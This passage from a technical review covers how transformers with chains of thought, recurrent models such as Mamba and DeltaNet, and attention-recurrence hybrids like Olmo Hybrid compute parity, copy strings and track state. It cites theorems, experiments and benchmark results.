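1. Fix a share of the bits so that every vector the model computes from the input depends on at most c of the others, where c does not grow with N.
2. Go through the chain token by token. Writing a token involves H heads in each of L layers, and each head reads one position. Fixing at most c·H·L more bits is enough to determine the token.
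3. A chain of T tokens is therefore fully determined once c·H·L·T more bits are fixed.
4. If T grows more slowly than N, the answer is settled while some bits are still free, which can't happen if the model computes parity correctly.

c may be extremely large, as it was in Hahn's proof, so the theorem gives no minimum for a string of, say, 1,000 bits. It does rule out chains whose length grows like √N or log N. The chain of running parities has N steps, so its length is optimal up to a constant factor.

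That factor lets models skip some intermediate answers in practice. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of 1 to 500 bits and let them write only every second answer, every third, and so on. The models still succeeded when they wrote about every third answer, but not with much longer gaps. With every third answer, each step combines the previous answer with three new bits, so its sensitivity is 4, compared with 2 when every answer is written.

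The tokens also have to carry information. Some language models answer better after writing meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, because the extra positions give them room for more computation. But Amiri and colleagues proved that, to compute parity with hard attention, a transformer would need a number of dots that grows faster than any power of N. In their experiments, dots helped much less than real intermediate results, even when there were many more dots than input bits.

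A similar all-or-nothing theorem holds for every yes-or-no task that a finite-state automaton can solve. Either a hard-attention transformer can solve the task with no written steps, or the number of steps it needs grows at least in proportion to the input length.

These limits don't apply to softmax attention. Kozachinskiy and colleagues construct a four-layer transformer that computes parity without a chain, but training has not produced a solution of that kind that works at every length. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a realistic transformer could both express and learn a chain much shorter than N.

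### Finding the next bit

Each step in the table above is simple once the model has found its two inputs, the previous answer and the new bit. The previous answer is easy to find because it is the last token. The new bit is harder to find. If the model reads N bits and a marker before writing its answers, the new bit is always N positions back, and N varies from string to string, as in copying by position.

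The model could instead rewrite each bit next to its intermediate result and use the rewritten bits to find its place in the input. This means copying a binary string by content, which fails when the string repeats itself. Parity tolerates slightly more mistakes than copying because skipping a 0 doesn't change the final answer, though skipping a 1 or reading it twice flips it.

Leviathan and colleagues used interleaved parity, which avoids the search because the two inputs of each step are always the last two tokens. Chi and colleagues describe earlier work that trained transformers on such strings and added a bias towards recent tokens. Without the bias, the model could add up all the bits instead of using the written answers. This remedy only works if the bits and answers alternate, but a question to a language model usually contains all the bits in a row.

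Kraus and colleagues identify two obstacles to long chains of thought. One is copying, and the other is finding the latest of several records of the same thing, such as the current value of a variable that has changed many times. Their signpost tokens, which make repeated content unambiguous, also let the model find the next bit when computing parity. With signposts, the input 1 0 1 1 could be written as a 1 b 0 c 1 d 1, and the chain of running parities as a 1 b 1 c 0 d 1. After writing c 0, the model writes the next label, d, finds the only d in the input, reads the bit after it and computes 0 XOR 1.

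Kraus and colleagues used a different method in their own parity experiment, one that needs no labels because the order of the bits doesn't matter. The model alternates between E for even and O for odd, starting with E, until it has written one more token than there are 1s in the input. The string 1 1 0 1 has three 1s, so the chain is E O E O, and its last token gives the answer, odd. At each step the model flips the last token and compares two counts to check whether it has written enough tokens, so it never has to look up a particular bit. Like majority, this comparison has an average sensitivity of at most about √n.

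Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with 25 million weights on strings of up to 30 bits and tested them on up to 60. The counting format worked well up to 60 bits, while a standard chain of thought failed to generalize. These results come from the best three runs for each format, chosen partly by their accuracy on strings longer than those in training, so they show what the format makes possible rather than how a typical run performs.

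Numbering the inputs mattered more on a harder relative of parity, in which the model tracks the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements. Parity is the same task with two objects, because each 1 swaps them. On the five-object task, numbering let the models handle sequences up to 1.7 times as long as those in training. Recording each change as an old value and a new one helped further, because the current value is then the one that appears more often as a new value than as an old one.

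A theorem by Kraus and colleagues explains why parity can be solved without labels. It assumes an idealized model of training, a fixed set of tokens and standard positional encodings. Under these assumptions, chains of thought can carry over to much longer inputs only on problems that threshold circuits of fixed depth can solve. Parity is one of these problems, but theorists believe that the task with five objects is not. The limit disappears if the number of labels can grow with the input.

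Long chains can also hurt performance. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, trained language models to judge whether statements in logic are true, either directly or after writing a proof. They trained on statements with short proofs and tested on statements with longer ones. Writing proofs generally helped when the statements were varied and the proofs fairly short. On the statements with the longest proofs, the direct models did better, by as much as 50 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model. The proof-writing models made fewer wrong judgments but often never finished their proofs. The paper did not test parity, but a parity chain also gets longer with every bit, and the model has to stop at the right point.

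### Models that repeat a step internally

A network can also compute the partial results internally instead of writing them as text. It does this by applying the same step repeatedly, and the number of repetitions must grow with the length of the string. Chi and colleagues' RegularGPT uses its layers as the repetitions. In each layer, every position reads itself and one earlier position, which is 1 place back in the first layer, then 2, 4, 8 and so on in later layers.

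The design fixes which positions to combine and how many layers to run, so the model only has to learn the rule for combining two partial results, which is XOR. The model scored perfectly whether 10% or 90% of the bits were 1s, so it was not relying on familiar counts of 1s.

The fixed pattern made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. On web text of the training length, the best RegularGPT had a perplexity of 26.4, compared with about 24.5 for ordinary transformers. When each position combined only 32 tokens per layer, perplexity rose to about 790 on texts four times the training length.

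Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, goes further and gives up attention. The network keeps one symbol for each position of the string and updates all the symbols at once, using a small convolution that sees only neighbouring positions. For parity, the rule it has to learn is that a position's new symbol is its input bit XOR the symbol to its left. Starting from zeros, the string 1 0 1 1 develops as follows:

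| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After step 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After step 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After step 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The correct running parities spread from left to right by one position per step. The network stops when nothing changes, so a string of L bits can take L + 1 steps. After each step, every position keeps only its most probable symbol, which removes small numerical errors before they can build up.

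Wei trained a network with fewer than 60 weights on 16-bit strings in about three seconds. It got every test string exactly right, up to a length of 1,000,000. The test used 1,000 strings at each length up to 1,024, but only 10 at 100,000 and one at 1,000,000.

The small number of long strings matters less than it seems, because the rule depends on only four combinations of bit and left neighbour, and 16-bit strings contain all of them many times. The same rule applies at every position, so a network that gets all four right will be right at every length. But this also made the task much easier than parity usually is. Wei trained the network on random states labelled with the correct next state, so the training data already contained the step-by-step method. The result shows that a network can apply a known rule repeatedly without error, but it doesn't show whether a network can discover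 the rule from final answers.

| | Chain of thought | RegularGPT | Wei's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where partial results are stored | Written tokens | Vectors in successive layers | One symbol per position, overwritten at each step |
| Sequential steps for 500 bits | 500 | 9 layers | 501 |
| What the design fixes | The order of the steps, if the training chains show it | Which positions to combine, the number of layers, shared weights | Local updates, one rule everywhere, rounding, when to stop |
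| What training has to find | Where the next bit is, XOR, when to stop | XOR | XOR, from labelled single steps |

Wei's network uses far more computation than parity requires. It updates every position at every step, so a million bits take about a trillion updates, while a recurrent network needs a million. But it can recover from a mistake. Each position recomputes its symbol at every step, so a later step would normally overwrite an error, while a wrong token in a chain of thought stays in the input to every later step.

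### Language models that reason before answering

Pretrained language models can write chains of thought without special training on parity. GPT-5 used this method at medium reasoning effort to pass the 128-bit test of Altabaa and colleagues, which required getting at least 122 of 128 strings right. A model that computes running parity and makes independent mistakes needs an error rate below about one in 2,400 steps to pass. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models can probably handle longer strings.

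A chain of thought helps some models more than others. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a parity task. It scored 49.6% without a chain of thought, which is no better than guessing, and 76.5% with chains averaging more than 10,000 characters. A 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained with reinforcement learning scored 98.3% with chains averaging about 1,700 characters in a short, predictable format, so learning a good procedure evidently helped more than writing at length.

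A model also has to write out steps when a problem needs them. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) tested GPT-4o on evaluating chains of logical operations such as XOR. With one operation, the model answered in a single token and was always right. With two XORs, it still answered all 50 questions in a single token but got only 62% right. Accuracy recovered on longer chains, where the model began to write out its reasoning. The failure was therefore worst on a fairly easy problem, because the model answered it without writing steps.

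The best models now rarely make errors in long chains, but the errors still accumulate. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested models on a different task, which concerns equivalences among up to 144 items. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 had error rates of about 1% with reasoning on. Gemini 3 Flash, which the study counts among the models without reasoning, had an error rate of about 22%. Even the reasoning models made more errors as the chains got longer.

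Amiri and colleagues also measured the chains of thought that two earlier reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, wrote when they solved parity. The length of these chains grew at least in proportion to the number of bits, so neither model used a shortcut.

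## Models with a running state, and hybrids, on both tasks

A chain of thought gives a transformer a running state made of text. Recurrent models have a running state built in, and for parity it can be a single number. The state starts at +1, and the model multiplies it by −1 at every 1 and by +1 at every 0. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the state is −1, −1, +1, −1 after each bit in turn. It is negative when the number of 1s so far is odd.

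Delétang and colleagues found that LSTMs learn parity easily, but LSTMs are slow to train because each state is a non-linear function of the state before it. Newer recurrent models train much faster, but for several years most of them could not compute parity.

### Why fast recurrent models failed at parity

Linear recurrent models, which include the state space model Mamba and a design called DeltaNet, restrict the update of the state h to

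h_t = A(x_t)·h_{t−1} + B(x_t)

Here x_t is the vector of the current token, and A and B are learned functions of it. Because the update is linear in the state, a computer can merge steps 1 and 2 while it merges steps 3 and 4, then combine the two results, so training can run in parallel, as it does for attention. The sign method fits this form if A is −1 when the token is 1 and +1 when it is 0, and B is always 0.

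Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, explain why the fast designs could not use it. An eigenvalue of a matrix is the factor by which it scales vectors along a particular direction, and a single number is its own eigenvalue. Grazzi and colleagues proved that a linear recurrent model with finite precision and a fixed number of layers can compute parity at every length only if some A(x) has an eigenvalue that is neither positive nor zero. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn had proved this earlier for diagonal matrices, which multiply each number in the state separately.

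The proof looks at a string of 1s. Its parity alternates forever, while the model applies the same A and B at every step. With B = 1 and a starting state of 0, three choices of A give:

| A | State after one, two, three and four 1s | On longer strings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Grows until the number format runs out |
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | Settles at 2 |
| −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | Alternates forever |

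With a positive factor, the state moves in one direction until rounding or the limit of the number format stops it, and after that the model's answer cannot change. A factor of 1 keeps a usable count for a while, since counting to 1,000 takes only 10 bits. But the output layer must then learn to tell odd counts from even ones, and this rapidly alternating function is also what makes the counting shortcut hard for transformers.

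Most fast designs kept their factors between 0 and 1. In Mamba, each factor is the exponential of a negative number. DeltaNet uses A = I − β·k·kᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, k is a unit vector computed from the token, and β lies between 0 and 1. This matrix multiplies the part of the state that points along k by 1 − β and leaves the rest unchanged. Such factors let a model forget gradually and keep the state from growing without bound. Some models also need positive factors for numerical reasons. Mamba2, for example, computes long products by adding logarithms, and a negative number has no real logarithm.

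Grazzi and colleagues extended the range to between −1 and 1 by replacing each factor s in Mamba with 2s − 1 and β in DeltaNet with 2β. The state still can't grow without bound, and the change adds no computation. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, illustrate the difference with k = (1, −1)/√2. If β is 1, the original DeltaNet matrix replaces two numbers in the state with their average, so the state no longer records which was larger. The new matrix swaps them, which is the operation parity requires at every 1.

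Grazzi and colleagues trained both versions on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 40 to 256. They scored the best of three runs on a scale where guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 1:

| Model | Parity, factors from 0 to 1 | Parity, factors from −1 to 1 | Modular arithmetic, factors from 0 to 1 | Modular arithmetic, factors from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.095 | 0.241 |
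| DeltaNet | 0.017 | 1.000 | 0.314 | 0.971 |

Allowing negative eigenvalues solved parity for both Mamba and DeltaNet, while a transformer scored 0.022 on parity in the same test. The change helped Mamba much less with modular arithmetic, because a real factor can flip a sign, which distinguishes only two cases. Grazzi and colleagues proved that counting modulo 3, or modulo any number that isn't a power of two, requires an eigenvalue with an imaginary part, as a rotation has. Products of Mamba's diagonal matrices never have one, but two of DeltaNet's reflections in a row can make a rotation. Two layers of reflections are enough for addition modulo any number.

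The factor must also depend on the token, because a fixed factor of −1 would flip the sign at every 0 as well. Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs*, studied networks whose matrix A is the same for every token and whose only non-linear steps come between layers. No such network of fixed depth can track a state on arbitrarily long strings. In their experiments on computing five parities at once over 20-step sequences, these networks failed with one or two layers and came close to solving the task with four or eight layers and more than 50 units in each. A network that multiplies its state by the input needed only five units, one for each parity.

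Rounding allows an exception to the rule about negative eigenvalues. In *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, Steifer (2026) constructed a DeltaNet with only positive factors that computes parity when every bit appears twice in the input. The state holds two numbers whose order encodes the parity so far. For each 1, the second of its two tokens subtracts part of the difference between the numbers. In exact arithmetic, this would bring them closer together without changing their order. But they are only one rounding step apart, and rounding enlarges the subtraction enough to reverse their order. Steifer proves that the construction works but reports no training experiment. Training seems unlikely to find this solution, since it uses only the smallest values that the number format can represent.

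### Copying with a fixed state

A fixed-size state can't hold an arbitrarily long random string. In 2024, Jelassi and colleagues tested strings well short of that limit. They trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters on random strings of up to 300 letters. They also trained a 40-million-parameter LSTM, the largest they could train successfully.

The transformers needed about 100 times fewer examples than Mamba to learn to copy 300 letters. The LSTM learned to copy shorter strings but never ones that long. In a second experiment, Jelassi and colleagues trained every model until it copied strings of up to 50 letters perfectly, then tested it on strings of up to 1,000. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length, while the transformers' accuracy fell much more gradually.

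Two versions of a lookup task give better evidence that memory is the problem. Each model received a string and a short run of letters from it, and had to write the letters that followed that run. When the run came after the string, the model had to store the whole string in case any part of it was needed, and Mamba and the LSTM did poorly on strings longer than the 30 tokens used in training. When the run came first, the model could detect it while reading the string and ignore everything else. The recurrent models then generalized perfectly and beat transformers that used ALiBi or no positional encoding.

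Jelassi and colleagues found the same gap in pretrained language models. They compared Pythia transformers of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters with Mamba models of similar sizes. All the models used the same tokenizer and were trained on the same text, and the Mamba models usually predicted it slightly better. But the smallest Pythia copied passages of web text better than the largest Mamba, although the large Mamba states had enough bits to hold the passages. Shuffling the words made the text harder to compress, and the largest Mamba then scored zero at 300 tokens. The smallest Pythia also beat the largest Mamba at finding a number in a phone book of 70 or more entries.

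These results are from early 2024, and some newer recurrent designs copy much better. Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues tested 24 architectures on 16 small tasks in their November 2026 benchmark, *Tasklets*. Each model had roughly 150,000 to 200,000 parameters and 100,000 training examples per task. The copy task used strings of 128 tokens and exact-match scoring. Softmax attention and several relatives of DeltaNet did well on copying and recall. Most models with diagonal matrices struggled, as did the LSTM.

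One likely reason is that DeltaNet stores pairs of keys and values and replaces the old value when a key recurs, so its state works like a small lookup table. The state had enough space for strings of this length, since each DeltaNet layer stores 2,048 numbers with the benchmark's settings, and 128 random tokens from a vocabulary of 292 carry only about 1,050 bits. The benchmark therefore measures how well the models use their state. It used the same string length for training and testing.

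Tasklets had two state-tracking tasks, computing a running sum modulo 10 and composing rearrangements of five objects. Attention and both families of linear recurrent models scored near zero, while the LSTM and a similar non-linear network, the GRU, did much better. Neither task is parity, and the scores don't contradict the perfect parity results of Grazzi and colleagues. Real diagonal matrices couldn't count modulo 10 even with negative eigenvalues, because ten is not a power of two. Zuhri and colleagues also ran Gated DeltaProduct, a variant of DeltaNet designed to improve state tracking, without negative eigenvalues.

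State tracking also used exact-match scoring, so a model with an independent 1% chance of error on each running answer would score about 28% on 128-token inputs.

### Combining recurrence with attention

A hybrid model contains both recurrent layers and attention layers. The two complement each other on the copy and parity tasks, so a hybrid should be able to do both. Merrill and colleagues tested this before they trained a hybrid large language model. Their recurrent layers were Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues. Gated DeltaNet is DeltaNet with an added factor that can shrink the whole state at once.

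They wrote three tasks as short pieces of code. State tracking starts with five variables, rearranges their values n times, and asks for the value of one. Recall lists m bits and asks for the bit at a given position. State-based recall combines the two: the variables hold positions in the list, the code swaps them repeatedly, and the model must report the bit at the position that one variable ends up holding. Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer, a purely recurrent model and a hybrid, along with versions of the last two without negative eigenvalues. At the hardest setting, with n or m equal to 128, the results were:

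| Model | State tracking | Recall | State-based recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Poor | Near perfect | Poor |
| Recurrent | Near perfect | 67.6% | Poor |
| Hybrid | Near perfect | Perfect | Near perfect |
| Recurrent, no negative eigenvalues | 22.3% | 67.2% | Poor |
| Hybrid, no negative eigenvalues | 36.3% | Perfect | 57.0% |
| Guessing | 20% | 50% | 50% |

Removing negative eigenvalues left recall almost unchanged but ruined state tracking, and the hybrid's attention layers could not make up for the loss. Yet Merrill and colleagues note that several hybrids from other developers, including Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, use Gated DeltaNet layers without negative eigenvalues.

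The training data made state tracking easier to learn than if it had given only final answers. In the two tasks that involved state tracking, the code contained checks that revealed a variable's current value along the way, and the models learned to predict these too. The experiment therefore does not show whether a hybrid could learn the procedure from final answers alone.

Merrill and colleagues also proved that a hybrid can solve state-based recall at every length, while neither a transformer nor a recurrent model can. The result for transformers relies on a conjecture in complexity theory, because composing swaps of five objects is harder than parity. Steifer avoids the conjecture by using a task built from parity. The model reads a string of bits followed by a position, and must output the XOR of the bit at that position and the parity of the whole string. For 1 0 1 1 and position 2,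 the answer is 0 XOR 1, which is 1.

One recurrent layer and two attention layers solve this task in a single pass. Steifer assumes that the model's numbers have the same few bits at every input length. Under this assumption, a purely recurrent model needs a state of at least n − 1 bits for a string of n bits, because the position arrives only after the string has ended. Writing intermediate results doesn't help, since they can't restore information the state has already lost. A model with only attention needs a chain of thought that grows at least as fast as some power of the input length. With attention weights rounded this coarsely, a head can give nonzero weight to only a limited number of positions, so circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can simulate the model. The four-layer parity construction of Kozachinskiy and colleagues avoids this limit because its numbers grow with the length of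 the string.

### How much a language model gains

Grazzi and colleagues ran the most direct test of negative eigenvalues in language models, training DeltaNet and Mamba models on 100 billion tokens of web text with and without them. Negative eigenvalues improved DeltaNet's predictions of code and mathematics, as one would expect if such text requires state tracking, but made Mamba's worse. The change that took parity from guessing to a perfect score barely affected general ability. On six question-answering and common-sense benchmarks, the largest DeltaNet, with 1.3 billion parameters, averaged 52.4% with negative eigenvalues and 53.1% without them.

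Replacing attention layers with recurrent ones had a clearer effect. Olmo Hybrid, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a 7-billion-parameter model based closely on the institute's transformer Olmo 3. Three of every four layers are recurrent (Gated DeltaNet) and the fourth is attention. Each recurrent layer stores about 0.55 million numbers regardless of text length, while a full attention layer stores between 67 and 268 million for 32,000 tokens, depending on the type of attention. Olmo Hybrid reached the same loss on web text as Olmo 3 with 35% fewer training tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer.

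The difference in loss at the end of training was small. Averaged over 11 kinds of text, the loss was 2.14 for the hybrid and 2.17 for the transformer, measured in nats, the natural-logarithm unit. That means the hybrid gave the correct next token a probability about 3% higher on average. Such a small difference is worth many training tokens because loss falls very slowly as data increases. Merrill and colleagues fitted the formula

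loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

to models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The transformer would need about 1.8 times as much data to make up that difference in B.

The hybrid's advantage is less certain when the exponents are free to vary, because the intervals for the individual coefficients mostly overlap. For models trained with 10²² arithmetic operations, the hybrid's projected loss is 0.042 lower than the transformer's, with a 95% interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

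The hybrid's benchmark gains do not appear where the theory predicts them. Merrill and colleagues use code to illustrate why tracking a state matters, but right after pretraining the hybrid scored 17.1 on coding tasks and the transformer 19.6. The hybrid did better on mathematics, at 27.0 against 23.3. After a further stage of training, it led slightly on code, at 32.9 against 32.1, but its training at that stage used a different mixture of data and merged two separate runs.

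The hybrid's results on long texts also depend on how the researchers extended the model to handle them. On the 64,000-token version of RULER, the hybrid scored 85.0 and the transformer 70.9, but the researchers extended the two models with different methods. When they used the transformer's method for both, the hybrid scored 76.9. On texts of 4,000 tokens, the transformer scored 95.8 and the hybrid 92.8.

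### Which words a hybrid predicts better

A small average gain could come from a large improvement on a few words or a slight improvement on most. To investigate this, Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, compared the losses of Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid on every token of the same texts. In prose, the hybrid's loss was lower by an average of 0.038 nats on content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 0.024 on function words, such as "of" and "the". The difference between the two groups remained after they adjusted for how common and how predictable the words were.

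The hybrid's advantage over the transformer almost disappeared when the next token completed a repeated passage and so could be copied from earlier in the text. This is partly expected, because such tokens are easy for both models and leave little loss to remove. But even after adjusting for difficulty, repetition shifted the comparison towards the transformer. The hybrid's advantage was also smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones in prose, code and markup.

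Three training runs with 1 billion parameters clarify the role of attention because one of the models was purely recurrent. The recurrent model ended training with about the same overall loss as the transformer. Its loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher than that of both models with attention on tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence, but lower than the transformer's on content words that did not complete a repeated passage. The overall loss therefore hid a weakness at copying that small copy tasks had already revealed.

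On those content words, the hybrid's advantage over the transformer was at most about 0.12 nats, compared with 0.06 over all tokens. The doubling is partly due to selection, because Li and Merrill chose the ten word classes where the larger hybrid had already shown the greatest advantage.

It is less clear that the hybrid gains on content words because it tracks a state. Li and Merrill hypothesize that recurrent layers help a model follow the people and objects in a text. In their controlled tests, each text introduced two people or things with different attributes, followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other material and then a question about one of them. The hybrid did better than the transformer on these tests but worse at closing a bracket opened earlier. But if a text links each person to a role once and never changes it, the task does not require a series of updates, and attention could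 in principle look up the answer. The hybrid's success on these tests is therefore not the advantage that the parity and swapping results predict.

### When the models write out their reasoning

Rawat, Flek and colleagues (2026) put the theory to a harder test in *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs*. They gave five artificial tasks to instruction-tuned versions of Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, with and without training to reason at length before answering. One was the state-based recall task on which the small hybrid had been almost perfect.

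Without reasoning, the large hybrid scored between 32% and 43% on that task, and the transformer between 43% and 53%. With reasoning, both models were almost perfect on four swaps and four items, then declined together towards chance at 64 swaps and 64 items. The small hybrid had learned the task from examples. The large one had the same kinds of layers, but training on ordinary text had not taught it a general way to track swaps.

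The reasoning hybrid did better on one of two other tasks, and the reasoning transformer did better on the other. In the first, the models had to follow a chain of collisions between particles, where each collision changes the velocities that the next one depends on. With 32 particles and 32 collisions, the hybrid scored 94% and the transformer 49%. With 64 of each, the hybrid scored 75%, while the transformer often ran out of tokens before answering. In the second, the models had to work out the value of a variable that depended on many others spread through the text. At the hardest setting, the transformer scored 56% and the hybrid 30%, compared with 25% for guessing. These results fit the theory, in which recurrence helps with long series of updates and attention helps with repeated lookups.

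Writing out the reasoning made a much larger difference than the choice of architecture. On the collisions task, neither model scored above 40% without written reasoning, and both were almost perfect on short chains with it. The comparison between architectures uses only one pair of models, and their later training may have differed, since only the hybrid versions are labeled SFT (supervised fine-tuning).
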